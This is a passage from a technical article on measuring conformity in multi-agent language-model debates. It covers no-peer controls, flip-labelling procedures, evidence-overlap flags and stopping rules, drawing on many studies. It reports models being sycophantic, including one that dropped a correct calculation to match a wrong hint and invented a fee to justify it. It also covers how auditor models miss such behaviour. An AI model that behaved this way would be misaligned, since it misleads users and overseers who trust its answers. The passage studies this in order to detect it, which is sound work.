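| Verdicts only against no peers | Knowing what the peers answered |
| Verdicts and reasons against verdicts only | The peers' reasons, plus the effect of a longer prompt |

In the `last_n` debate, agents D and E changed from "fail" to "pass". If D also answers "pass" in the no-peer run, it may well have changed without any influence from the other agents. If D keeps "fail" there but switches when it sees three votes for "pass", the verdicts alone were enough to change its answer. If D switches only when it also reads the reasons, something in that text changed its answer, and since "pass" is wrong, it was not a sound argument.

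A single rerun can't show why an agent changed its answer, because the model samples its answers. Rerunning D twenty times without peers would give a usable estimate of how often it changes its answer on its own. The agent without peers should also get as much computation as the debating one, as in the solo baseline of *Who Convinced Whom?*. Otherwise, the effect of thinking longer will be mistaken for the effect of peers.

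With five agents, Round 0 and all three runs take 20 calls, while Round 0 and one ordinary exchange take 10. In the GPT-4o experiment described next, the no-peer run used about 4,600 tokens for each debated question, the verdicts-only run 4,800 and the run with reasons 16,600. The two controls together therefore used a little over half as many tokens as the run with reasons. That much extra computation is practical on a calibration set but hard to justify in every live debate.

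### Counting the flips

Hao and colleagues ran this design on 1,040 exam questions on which their five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. They first classified a pair as reconsideration if the agent changed its answer without seeing its peers' responses, whatever happened in the other runs. They classified a pair as "strict conformity" if the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer when shown the verdicts.

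| Response pattern | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer on seeing verdicts | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable in both, adopted a peer's answer on seeing reasons | 487 | 9.4% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | 143 | 2.8% |

The conformity rate leaves out the pairs that changed alone:

$$\frac{960}{5{,}200-1{,}923} = \frac{960}{3{,}277} \approx 29.3\%.$$

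Without the control, the count would have been 2,436 instead of 960, because the agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing the verdicts. In more than half of those cases (1,342), the agents had also changed their answer in the no-peer run, though not always to the same one.

The three kinds of change also differ in direction:

| Change | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
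| With no peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| On seeing verdicts | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| On seeing reasons | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Each row covers a more stubborn group than the one above it, so the rows are not a fair comparison of verdicts with reasons.

The no-peer control ran only once per pair, so the 29.3% figure may count random changes as conformity. Suppose the agents ignored their peers and changed at random in 20% of all calls, always to an answer that some peer happened to hold. The control would exclude the 20% of agents that changed in that run. But 20% of the remaining agents would still change in the verdicts-only run, and the calculation would report 20% conformity where there was none. A second no-peer run would measure this error by showing how many agents that kept their answers in the first run switch to a peer's answer without seeing it. A single control can also miss conformity,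 because an agent that changes by chance in the control is excluded even if its peers would have swayed it.

Another of the team's experiments showed that the verdicts do have a large effect. The team took 250 agents that had been wrong and had stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, and showed each of them four made-up peer verdicts. When none of the four was correct, 5.6% of the agents ended up with the correct answer, compared with 14.0% when one was correct, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Only the displayed verdicts differed between these conditions, so chance can't explain the rise.

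The control's wording also affects how often agents change their answers. On 198 graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". If a study used the first wording in its control and the second in its debate, the effect of the wording would look like peer influence. The main prompts also showed each agent its previous answer but not its reasoning, whereas the standard protocol shows the agent its whole earlier response. Agents that can reread their reasoning may keep their answers more often.

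### What the peers added to the group's answer

Individual accuracy on the debated questions rose with each addition, from 36.9% in Round 0 to 42.2% after reconsidering alone, 44.5% with verdicts, and 45.9% with verdicts and reasons. The accuracy of the majority vote, which is what a system would return, was no higher with verdicts or reasons than after reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, it was 76.22% in Round 0, 77.35% after reconsidering alone, 77.18% with verdicts, and 77.35% with verdicts and reasons.

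The full exchange did no better than the no-peer control, and it used 57% more tokens (7,019 per question against 4,469). Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, which rules out a large benefit in this setting but not a small one.

The agents had few chances to learn from one another, which partly explains the result. Five copies of one model tend to miss the same questions. Of the 1,811 agents that started out wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% had a majority of correct peers. The result covers a single exchange on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't rule out a gain from mixed models or longer debates.

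### Differences between models

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models on the same 4,900 questions. The conformity rates for those two follow from their counts:

| Model | Questions with disagreement | Changed with no peers | Stable agents that adopted a peer's answer on seeing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,048 | 37.0% | 29.3% (960 of 3,277) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% (136 of 621) |
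| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% (169 of 437) |

The two newer models made almost equal numbers of harmful and beneficial adoptions (39 and 40 for DeepSeek, 37 and 39 for Qwen). Qwen changed 74.1% of its answers when it reconsidered alone but only 47.8% when it saw its peers' verdicts, so seeing the verdicts may have made its answers more stable. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give a conformity of minus 26 points, which is why the calculation has to follow individual agents. A single control is also least reliable for a model this unstable, and much of the 38.7% could be drift.

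The effect of the number of peers on each side differs between large and small models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models with seven peers and varied how many were allies, meaning peers who did not support the wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed in 7.1% of cases with no ally, 4.3% with two and 0.3% with four. The smallest models conformed in 27.8% of cases with no ally and 25.2% with two, but only 3.5% with four, when allies outnumbered the other peers. A control run that uses a single vote split can therefore miss how a model reacts to other splits.

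### Reasons, or just more text

The difference between the last two runs looks like a measure of persuasion. To test this, Hao and colleagues showed an agent one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varied what the peer wrote. The filler text said, at some length, that the answer fitted the question well, and never touched on the problem itself. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer:

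| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Verdict and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Verdict and filler | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Verdict and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The team had picked cases in which GPT-4o was likely to give in, so the levels can't be applied to ordinary debates, and comparing them across columns would be unfair to GPT-4o. The pattern within each column is more useful. Filler made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer than a bare claim did, and made DeepSeek less likely. For GPT-4o at least, some of what looks like persuasion may be a reaction to text that resembles an argument. A fourth run, with filler as long as the argument, would separate this reaction from persuasion. In this experiment the plausible argument was about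 100 tokens longer than the filler, so the two differed in length as well as content.

Arguments can also mislead an agent that faces no group. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by showing each one a coherent argument for a wrong option after it had answered an exam question correctly, without saying that anyone disagreed. The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. When the prompt added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, the rate rose for all seven, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The introduction to each argument did say that it supported another choice "as correct", which is itself a mild cue. Still, evidence that reasons changed an agent's answer does not establish that the reasons were good.

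### Unrelated reasons as a control

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a different control for the longer prompt. In *The Cost of Consensus*, which Bertalanič and Fortuna presented in May 2026, teams of ten copies of a small model answered alone and then revised twice. In the debate, each agent read the other nine. In one control it read nothing from its peers, and in the other it read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard contains maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains exam questions from five difficult subjects. These are the accuracies of the final vote:

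| Benchmark and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

The debate did worse than the no-peer control in every row. When the study compared the debate with the better of the two controls in each row, the loss was significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama.

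The cause of the change in agreement is clearer. On GSM-Hard, the share of Qwen agents giving the most common answer reached 83.5% after the debate, compared with 73.0% with no peers and 71.4% with unrelated reasoning. The unrelated reasoning made the prompt longer without increasing agreement, so the extra ten points must come from what the peers wrote about the problem. Despite this higher agreement, the agents were right less often.

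The control has flaws, some of which Bertalanič and Fortuna point out. Reasoning about another maths problem may still demonstrate a useful calculation, which could explain why Qwen did better with it than without it. The unrelated material was also shorter, with about 11,100 prompt tokens per problem for Qwen compared with 15,800 in the debate.

The most extreme result, Ministral's drop to 20.7%, is also the least reliable. Agents had a limit of 350 tokens per answer on GSM-Hard, and Ministral's agents wrote an average of 338 tokens each in the debate, which suggests that many were cut off before they gave an answer. In a pilot on MMLU-Hard, the same limit had invalidated 82.2% of Ministral's answers, and the team raised it to 1,024 there but not on GSM-Hard. Ministral's agents reportedly abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time on GSM-Hard, but that figure probably includes many cases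 where the agent reached the token limit before giving an answer.

The study also reports a "modal sycophancy rate", the chance that an agent adopts the most common peer answer from the previous round. This rate was 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. But Qwen agents with no peers already reached 81.7% agreement on those questions, so many agents would have given the popular answer anyway.

### Collapse rates without a control

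Other measures use only the debate itself. Among debates where the agents start with different answers and at least one is right, the disagreement collapse rate in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* is the share that do not end in unanimous agreement on the correct answer. On common-sense questions, the rate was 86.4% for two copies of Llama-3.3-70B and 49.4% for three. Yao and colleagues attribute such failures to sycophancy, but the rate also counts debates in which the disagreement persists, so two agents that never changed their answers would score 100% without any conformity.

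A second measure, the negative agreement rate, is meant to capture how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. The printed formula is slightly different and counts how often a disagreement that includes a correct answer is followed by a round in which no agent is right. For a third measure, the sycophancy score, GPT-5-mini reads the debate and rates how far an agent echoes the others on a scale from 0 to 100.

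Across the settings on common-sense questions, the second and third measures had a correlation of 0.902. This is less informative than it looks because the instructions to GPT-5-mini define sycophancy partly as changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning, so flips affect both measures. Without a no-peer run, neither measure can rule out that an agent would have changed its answer alone and then wrote a short, agreeable explanation.

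The same team's experiment with personas gives better causal evidence. They used system prompts to make each agent a "troublemaker", a "peacemaker" or something in between. In debates between two copies of Qwen3-32B, accuracy was lowest when both were peacemakers. So agreeableness causes some loss, but accuracy across all 45 combinations ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%.

Earlier evidence from Wynn and colleagues has a similar gap. They ran ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three benchmarks. Two rounds of debate gave lower accuracy than a vote on the agents' independent answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on exam questions. Debate improved accuracy for six of the ten groups on grade-school maths.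 Many of the differences are small compared with the standard errors.

Agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and promising them a payoff for correct answers didn't reduce the correct-to-wrong changes. Agents whose answer no other agent shared changed it most often. These results look like conformity, but an answer that no other agent gives is also more likely to be a shaky one, which the agent might have dropped on any second try. Rerunning the agents without showing them their peers' answers would have shown how often that happens.

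### When following the peers is rational

Even a perfect control can show only that the verdicts changed an agent's answer. It can't show that the agent was wrong to let them, because others' conclusions are often good evidence.

Take a question with two options and even prior odds. An agent that is right 70% of the time answers "fail", and four peers, each also right 70% of the time, answer "pass". If all five answered independently, the odds in favour of "fail" are

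$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^4 = \left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^3 = \frac{27}{343},$$

so the agent's own answer has a probability of $27/370 \approx 7\%$ of being right. It should switch, even though it has seen no argument. If the four peers are exact copies of one another, they amount to a single opinion, the odds are $\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1$, and the probability is 50%.

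An agent will usually be unsure which of these cases it faces. Let $c$ be the probability that the four are copies. The agent's own answer is then right with these probabilities:

| Probability that the peers are copies | Probability that the agent's own answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a small suspicion of copying makes the four votes much weaker evidence, but it never makes staying the better bet. Under these assumptions, a careful reasoner would switch after seeing only the verdicts, but the matched design would record that switch as strict conformity.

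The assumptions often fail in practice. The GPT-4o agents were right only 36.9% of the time on the questions they debated, because these were hard questions on which the agents disagreed. Even when it is sensible for an agent to switch its answer, the switch adds nothing to the final vote if it only repeats what the Round 0 votes already contained. The agent's own answer may improve while the group's does not, which fits the results above.

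There is some evidence that agents follow correct peers more readily than wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared the two at equal levels of support for the agent's own answer. When agents saw only their peers' verdicts, they switched from a wrong answer to a correct one in 33.1% of cases where a correct peer was available, and from a correct answer to a wrong one in 24.4%. Agents that followed their peers blindly would show no such gap. But the gap is modest, and after seeing the verdicts, agents still gave up 295 of the 1,466 correct answers (20%) that they had kept when reconsidering alone.

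Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this reading more generally in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took exam questions that four current models could answer, added a claim that a wrong option was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models chose the wrong option more often when the source seemed more reliable, and expert sources swayed them more than the user's own belief did. They gave in to the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that seeking approval isn't the main cause.

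Models that resist bad claims also tend to resist good ones. In a test where half the claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a source described as trustworthy made the claim, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also ignored many corrections it should have accepted. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 weights that supported deference to users, and the models then accepted fewer useful corrections from reliable sources as well. These experiments tested responses to users and outside sources, so applying the results to debating peers is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

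*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) supports the same conclusion for peer influence. It argues that an agent facing a unanimous group has only its own answer and the group's to go on. An instruction can make it favour one or the other, but can't help it judge when to change its answer. The warning against following peers that Hao's team tried reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones. If the agent reasons through the question first, it also has a derivation that it can check independently of the group.

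Shapira and colleagues propose judging an update by the evidence available at the time, since an agent can't know the answer key. By that standard, the counts of 295 harmful and 349 beneficial changes show how following the peers affected accuracy, but not which agents were wrong to follow them. A better test of conformity would keep the peers' verdicts fixed and vary what the agent is told about the peers, for example that they are right 50% or 90% of the time, or that all four are copies of one model. An agent that treats votes as evidence should switch less often when the votes are weaker evidence, so one that switches just as often in every version is conforming in the sense that matters here.

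### A probe that changed every answer

Control runs require extra calls, and a possible substitute is a single question that tests how firmly an agent holds its answer. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tried this in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, using Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require combining several facts. They wanted to find cases where three sampled answers agreed but a debate would still help. No measure of disagreement can detect these cases.

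For each of 127 such unanimous answers, the model had to give exactly one reason why the answer might be wrong and then write "CHANGE" or "KEEP". It changed all 127, of which 66 had been right and 61 wrong. A debate would have corrected the vote in 17 of the 127 cases, or 13.4%. Because the probe never returned "KEEP", the rate among changed answers was also 13.4%, and the probe gave no information about which answers were wrong or which ones a debate would correct.

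The three researchers avoid calling this result extreme sycophancy, though it looks like it, because a model that has just written a reason against an answer may pick "CHANGE" merely to complete the form consistently. They suggest asking instead for a reason why the answer might be *right*. They think a flip rate near zero would then indicate sycophancy, and one that stayed near 100% would indicate compliance with the format. This test would still be ambiguous, because the flip rate would also drop to zero for a model that goes along with whatever direction the prompt suggests.

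Another problem is that the probe included only the first 2,000 characters of the source passages, which ran to roughly 2,000 tokens, or about four times as much text, so the evidence for the original answer was probably missing in many cases. A fairer version would supply the full passages, swap the order of the two options, and include a condition that doesn't ask for a reason. It would be worth using only if the model then changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

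## Checking whether a change of answer cites new evidence

Control runs show which inputs change an agent's answer, but not whether the agent had a good reason to change it. Checking the reason requires comparing what the agent wrote before and after the flip. This can be done on finished debates, and there is usually little to read. In Shu's panel of seven judges, the first exchange produced fewer than one flip per program on average.

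The procedure below uses the messages that agents show one another, because some developers hide a model's separate thinking text or release only a summary of it. Both the messages and the thinking text may be inaccurate about what changed the answer, so the labels apply only to the reasons an agent gave.

### A procedure for each flip

1. List the reasons in the agent's trace before the flip and in its trace afterwards. A reason is a single claim that someone could check on its own, such as "Python treats `-0` as `0`".
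2. Mark the reasons in the later trace that the earlier one lacked. A reworded reason isn't new.
3. Find the source of each new reason. It may come from a peer's message, a document, a tool or the agent's own work.
4. Check whether the new reason is true, and whether it supports the new verdict over the old one.
5. Label the flip. It is grounded if at least one new reason passes both checks, and ungrounded if there is no new reason or every new reason fails. It is undecidable if no reason passes and at least one can't be checked, or if a trace is missing.

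Suppose that agents D and E, which moved from "fail" to "pass" on `last_n`, wrote the following:

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason in Round 0** | `last_n([4, 7, 9], 0)` returns the whole list | If `n` is larger than the list, the function returns too few items |
| **New reason in Round 1** | Negative slices are the usual way to take the last items of a list | The docstring limits `n` to `len(items)` |
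| **Source** | Agent A's message | Agent B's message, which quotes the docstring |
| **Is it true?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Does it support "pass" over "fail"?** | No, because it doesn't address `n = 0` | Yes, because it removes E's only objection |
| **Label** | Ungrounded | Grounded |

Agent D dropped a decisive counterexample without rebutting it. A checker should look for dropped reasons as well as new ones, and here it could test the counterexample by running the call. Agent E had reached the right verdict for a bad reason, then switched to the wrong one when a peer corrected that reason. Its flip counts as "grounded" even though "pass" is wrong, so the answer still needs a separate check.

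If E had instead cited a project style guide that forbids calls with `n = 0`, and nobody had a copy of the guide, the flip would be undecidable.

The source of a reason doesn't affect whether a change of answer is labeled grounded, since the purpose of a debate is to learn from peers. The source does matter when counting the support for the final answer. If four agents change their answers and cite a failing test that the fifth one found, all four changes may be grounded, but they all rely on the same test.

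An agent may also give the vote as its reason for changing its answer, for example that three of the five agents chose "pass". The procedure labels this change ungrounded because the agent cites nothing about the code. The change may still be sensible, since independent votes can be good evidence.

### What counts as new without outside documents

When the agents debate `last_n`, the answer follows from the code, the docstring and the rules of Python, so in a strict logical sense no message can add information about the question. But a language model doesn't notice every consequence of what it reads, so a message can still give an agent a reason that is new to it.

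Such a reason is usually a calculation, like the ruby count of 140 that corrected part of the gem problem; a counterexample, like the call with `n = 0`; or an objection, like the docstring's limit on `n`. Each is specific enough to be wrong, so it can be checked, unlike "I looked at the code again more carefully."

A reason that is absent from the earlier trace may still have influenced the earlier answer. Agents leave reasons out, especially when the prompt asks for a short reply, and some systems pass on only an excerpt. A checker that compares excerpts will mark a reason as new if the system cut it from the earlier excerpt. Saving the full messages and asking agents for all their main reasons in Round 0 would reduce this error.

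Models can also disagree about how to split a trace into separate reasons. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet divide the same 150 reasoning texts into individual claims. The two sets of claims overlapped by 0.49 on average, where 1 is a complete match. Scores based on either set ranked the three tested methods in the same order, but two random rankings of three methods would match one time in six. Averages over many flips are therefore safer than the label on any single flip.

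In the same study, three raters judged 200 items. When they scored the faithfulness of the reasoning from 1 to 5, they agreed about as often as chance would predict (pairwise kappa between −0.01 and 0.03). They agreed more on the yes-or-no question of whether the text contained an unsupported claim (kappa between 0.15 and 0.58). This favours asking a checker, human or model, narrow questions about one reason at a time.

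### Belief dispersion and overlapping citations

An approach that takes less work is to compare which passages the agents cite, without checking what the passages establish. Chang and Geng (January 2026) proposed this in *RAudit* as part of a protocol for auditing reasoning without an answer key. The protocol combines measures of how much the agents' beliefs differ and how much their citations overlap.

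For the first measure, each agent $i$ gives a probability distribution $p_i$ over the possible answers, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions. Belief dispersion is their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$JS = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i),$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy. It subtracts the agents' average individual uncertainty from the uncertainty of the pooled belief, which leaves the part due to disagreement.

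If each agent gives only a verdict, its distribution puts probability 1 on that answer. Every $H(p_i)$ is then zero and $\bar p$ is the vote shares, so $JS$ equals verdict entropy. For the 3–2 vote on `last_n`, both are 0.97 bits.

The two measures differ only when agents report probabilities. If one agent gives "pass" a 60% chance and another gives it 40%, their verdicts are split and verdict entropy is 1 bit. The dispersion is only $1 - 0.971 = 0.029$ bits, because both agents are unsure and their beliefs are close.

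The second measure is the Jaccard similarity of the passages that two agents cite, meaning the number of passages both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites:

$$Ov = \frac{|\mathcal E_A \cap \mathcal E_B|}{|\mathcal E_A \cup \mathcal E_B|}.$$

RAudit flags sycophancy when dispersion falls by more than a threshold $\delta_s$ and the overlap in cited evidence falls in the same round. The idea is that agents who persuade one another should end up citing the same evidence. If they agree more while citing less of the same evidence, something other than the evidence may have caused the agreement.

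The version of the `last_n` debate with a majority for "fail" shows how this works. Agent A votes "fail" from the start, while agent D moves from "pass" to "fail":

| | Agent A cites | Agent D cites | Overlap | Dispersion between A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 0** | Code line, call with `n = 0` | Code line, call with `n = 2` | 1/3 | 1 bit |
| **Round 1, D accepts the failing test** | Code line, call with `n = 0` | Code line, call with `n = 0` | 2/2 = 1 | 0 |
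| **Round 1, D follows the vote** | Call with `n = 0` | Docstring | 0/2 = 0 | 0 |

The votes are the same in both versions of Round 1. Overlap rises from 1/3 to 1 in one version and falls from 1/3 to 0 in the other, so for any $\delta_s$ below 1 bit, the flag is raised only when D follows the vote.

The flag misses errors when every agent copies the same bad citation. Suppose agent A votes "pass" and wrongly reports that `last_n([4, 7, 9], 0)` returns an empty list. If every other agent cites that result and also votes "pass", the overlap rises to 1 and the flag does not trigger. Running the call would reveal the mistake.

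The measure also raises false alarms when agents agree for different good reasons. In Round 1, A might cite only the failing call while D cites the Python rule that `-0` equals `0`. Each has a sound reason for "fail", but their overlap drops to zero, so the measure flags their agreement. A debate should encourage this kind of agreement, because two independently found reasons are usually better support than one reason that everybody repeats.

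Overlap also fails as a measure in other cases. If two agents have no citations in common at the start, overlap can't fall, so the flag can't trigger. If neither cites anything, the formula divides zero by zero. In maths and code, agents often quote the same problem statement throughout, which keeps overlap constant. An appendix also treats constant overlap as a sign of sycophancy, but the formula for the flag requires overlap to fall.

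Even a correct flag may not lead to a challenge. An auditor model scores each agent's reasoning from 0 to 1, and a controller combines the flag with the average score to decide how to prompt the agents next. When the agents agree and their average score is above the target, the controller's only option is to prompt them to consolidate and to make the debate less contentious. Agents that conform but write well enough to score above the target would therefore be encouraged to keep their answer.

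### What the RAudit experiments tested

Chang and Geng report no test of the overlap flag in a debate. Their main experiments use a single agent, which answers a question, reads an auditor's comments and answers again. With only one agent, there is no dispersion or overlap to measure. An appendix includes a lemma that the flag "correctly identifies social conformity", but the proof starts by defining agreement without shared evidence as sycophantic, so it is circular.

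The experiments test something close to step 4 of the procedure, which is whether a model can find faulty reasoning without knowing the correct answer. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". The auditor pointed out that the conclusion didn't match the calculation, and Llama changed its answer to 45.

This example comes from a test on 500 grade-school maths problems, to which the researchers added a confident wrong hint. The hint lowered six models' accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. After an audit in a firm tone, accuracy recovered by 2.6 to 6.4 points.

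The size of this recovery is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The accuracies imply that the firm audit produced a net gain of about 124 correct answers across the six models, but an appendix that counts individual changes lists 46 corrections and 32 new errors, a net gain of 14.

The audit could also do harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that the cost of a house exceeded a budget by $9,500. A polite auditor then asked whether the incorrect hint of $11,403 meant the model had missed a setup fee, and the model added a made-up fee to reach that number. Chang and Geng attribute such failures to the polite tone, but this auditor also repeated the wrong hint and suggested an excuse for accepting it. Checking where the setup fee came from would have caught the error, because the problem never mentions one.

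The second test used causal questions, each with a built-in trap such as a confounder (a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and its effect). When the auditor named the type of trap, accuracy rose by 9.7 points for Llama and 8.0 for Claude, but fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o. For every model, about half of the errors the auditor detected remained after revision.

The auditor often noticed that something was wrong but misidentified it. It was right 86.1% of the time when it named confounding, but only 33.3% when it named selection bias and 14.5% when it named feedback loops. In 51 cases, none of the five models in this test recovered. Most of these answers contained a coherent but wrong argument, which a check for internal consistency can't detect. Another eight had only the label "VALID", with no reasoning to check.

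The results also depended heavily on the judge. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and then the stronger GPT-5.2 assess the same responses to the causal questions. The table shows the number of answers that changed from wrong to right after criticism, minus the number that changed from right to wrong:

| Model under test | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
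| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

Criticism appeared to help four of the five models when GPT-4o was the judge, but only one when GPT-5.2 was. Chang and Geng conclude that weaker judges hide sycophancy. That is plausible, but a stronger judge can also be too strict, and only a comparison with reliable labels would show which judge was more accurate. GPT-4o was also the default auditor for its own answers, although the design calls for an auditor from a different model family.

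The models tested date from 2023 to 2025 and are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents' behavior. The effect of the judge is more likely to hold for current agents. Anyone who uses a model to label flips should first test it on flips with known labels.

### Stopping when the claims stop changing

Belief-Delta uses a record of claims and evidence to decide when to end a debate. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, November 2026) introduced it for a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. DeepSeek-R1-32B plays all three roles in the system: an Advocate that looks for support, a Skeptic that looks for problems, and an Arbitrator that updates the record.

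The record lists each claim with a confidence level and one of four states: supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Every supported claim must include a verbatim 120-character snippet from a paper's abstract. If the snippet is missing, the system rejects the record and generates it again, up to three times.

After each round, the rule counts the claims whose state has changed or whose confidence has moved by more than 0.10. With $m_t$ for this count and $|\mathcal B_t|$ for the number of claims in the record,

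$$\Delta\mathcal B_t = \frac{m_t}{\max(|\mathcal B_t|, |\mathcal B_{t+1}|)}.$$

The debate continues if $\Delta\mathcal B_t$ is at least 0.10 and stops otherwise. One changed claim out of ten gives exactly 0.10, so the debate continues. One out of eleven gives about 0.09, so it stops, even if the changed claim was the most important.

The formula counts changes in the system's beliefs, not new snippets, so a high value doesn't mean that the changes were grounded in new evidence. $\Delta\mathcal B_t$ can stay at zero when the agents find a second paper in favour of a claim they already support, and it goes up if the Skeptic persuades the Arbitrator to mark a claim as contested without finding anything new.

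The rule also matches claims by their exact wording and leaves added and dropped claims out of $m_t$. If the system rewords three of ten claims and marks all three as refuted, none of those changes counts. Eze acknowledges that the rule can therefore understate change.

The experiment applied three stopping rules to 40 hypotheses about language models:

| Rule | Calls per run | Average rounds | Runs that stopped prematurely | Runs that continued too long |
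|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-Delta | 8.28 | 1.05 | 77.5% | 0% |
| One round | 8.00 | 1.00 | 87.5% | 0% |
| Three rounds | 19.52 | 2.92 | 85.0% | 62.5% |

Belief-Delta made 2.4 times fewer calls than the three-round schedule, almost entirely because 36 of the 40 runs stopped after one round, when $\Delta\mathcal B_t$ was zero. The system asks clarifying questions after each debate, but in the experiment it always received the scripted reply "I don't have additional context". This reply added no information, so the record didn't change.

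This shows that the rule can stop a debate when no information arrives. It provides almost no evidence on whether the rule would let a debate continue when useful information does arrive, which is the harder part of the problem. A better test would supply a relevant paper in some runs and an empty reply in others, then compare how often the debate continued.

Eze counts a stop as premature if more than 30% of the claims are still unresolved. By that definition, even stopping after three rounds was premature in 34 of 40 runs, so the main problem was probably a lack of decisive evidence in the abstracts. The difference between Belief-Delta (31 runs) and a single round (35 runs) may well be noise, since the two procedures were nearly identical.

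An audit of the snippets found that a quotation often provides little support for the claim it accompanies. A separate classifier, trained to judge whether one text implies another, gave the supported claims an average probability of only 0.34. The audit counted 21.7% of them as hallucinated, compared with 25.9% for a single model that criticised its own work, a difference that was not statistically significant. The classifier may have scored some claims too low, because a short extract can leave out context the claim depends on. A checker still has to read the quotation before labelling a change of answer as grounded.

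### Counting agreement only when the evidence has moved

*TRACE* applies a similar idea to the whole group. Its evidence ledger records each piece of evidence raised in a debate and the result of checking it. Agreement counts only if the agents' beliefs changed as the ledger gained new, audited entries.

When agent D switched to "pass" in the `last_n` debate, its new ledger entry would state that negative slices are the usual way to take the last items. The audit would find this true but irrelevant to `n = 0`. Agent E's correction about the docstring would count as evidence, but only against the objection it answers. D's failing call would remain in the ledger after D abandoned it, and would contradict the unanimous "pass".

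The scheme includes three checks on the ledger. A judge who hasn't seen the debate should be able to reach the same verdict from the ledger alone. Removing a decisive piece of evidence should change the verdict, and swapping the agents' roles should not. These checks are stricter than looking for an entry in the same round as a change of answer, since the two could easily coincide by chance in a long debate with many entries.

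*TRACE* also separates what an agent stated from what the evaluator had to fill in. An agent that cites a test often doesn't explain why the result matters, and a generous evaluator will supply the explanation. *TRACE* records that explanation as "reconstructed" so that the evaluator's reasoning isn't counted as the agent's. The procedure for labelling flips should do the same, because a capable model can invent a good justification for almost any change of answer.

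In one of the scheme's worked examples, the question is whether schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, given that students who take lessons do better in maths. One objection is that family income could explain both the lessons and the higher scores. The reply that some studies control for income fails the audit because the controls are only partial. The debate ends without a verdict on whether lessons raise scores, but with a note of what evidence would help, such as a study that assigns lessons at random. Further discussion of the same observational data could not have settled the question.

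The design is sensible, but *TRACE* reports no experiments and leaves evaluation to future work. We therefore don't know how often a ledger would distinguish grounded agreement from conformity, or how many useful reasons an auditor would wrongly reject.

### What a debate can do without outside input

Shin offers a mathematical argument that debates lose touch with the evidence unless they go back to it. Let $E$ be the evidence and $O^t$ the agents' combined output in round $t$. The mutual information $I(E; O^t)$ measures how much reading that output reduces uncertainty about the evidence, averaged over all possible cases. If each round depends on the evidence only through the previous round's output, the debate forms a chain

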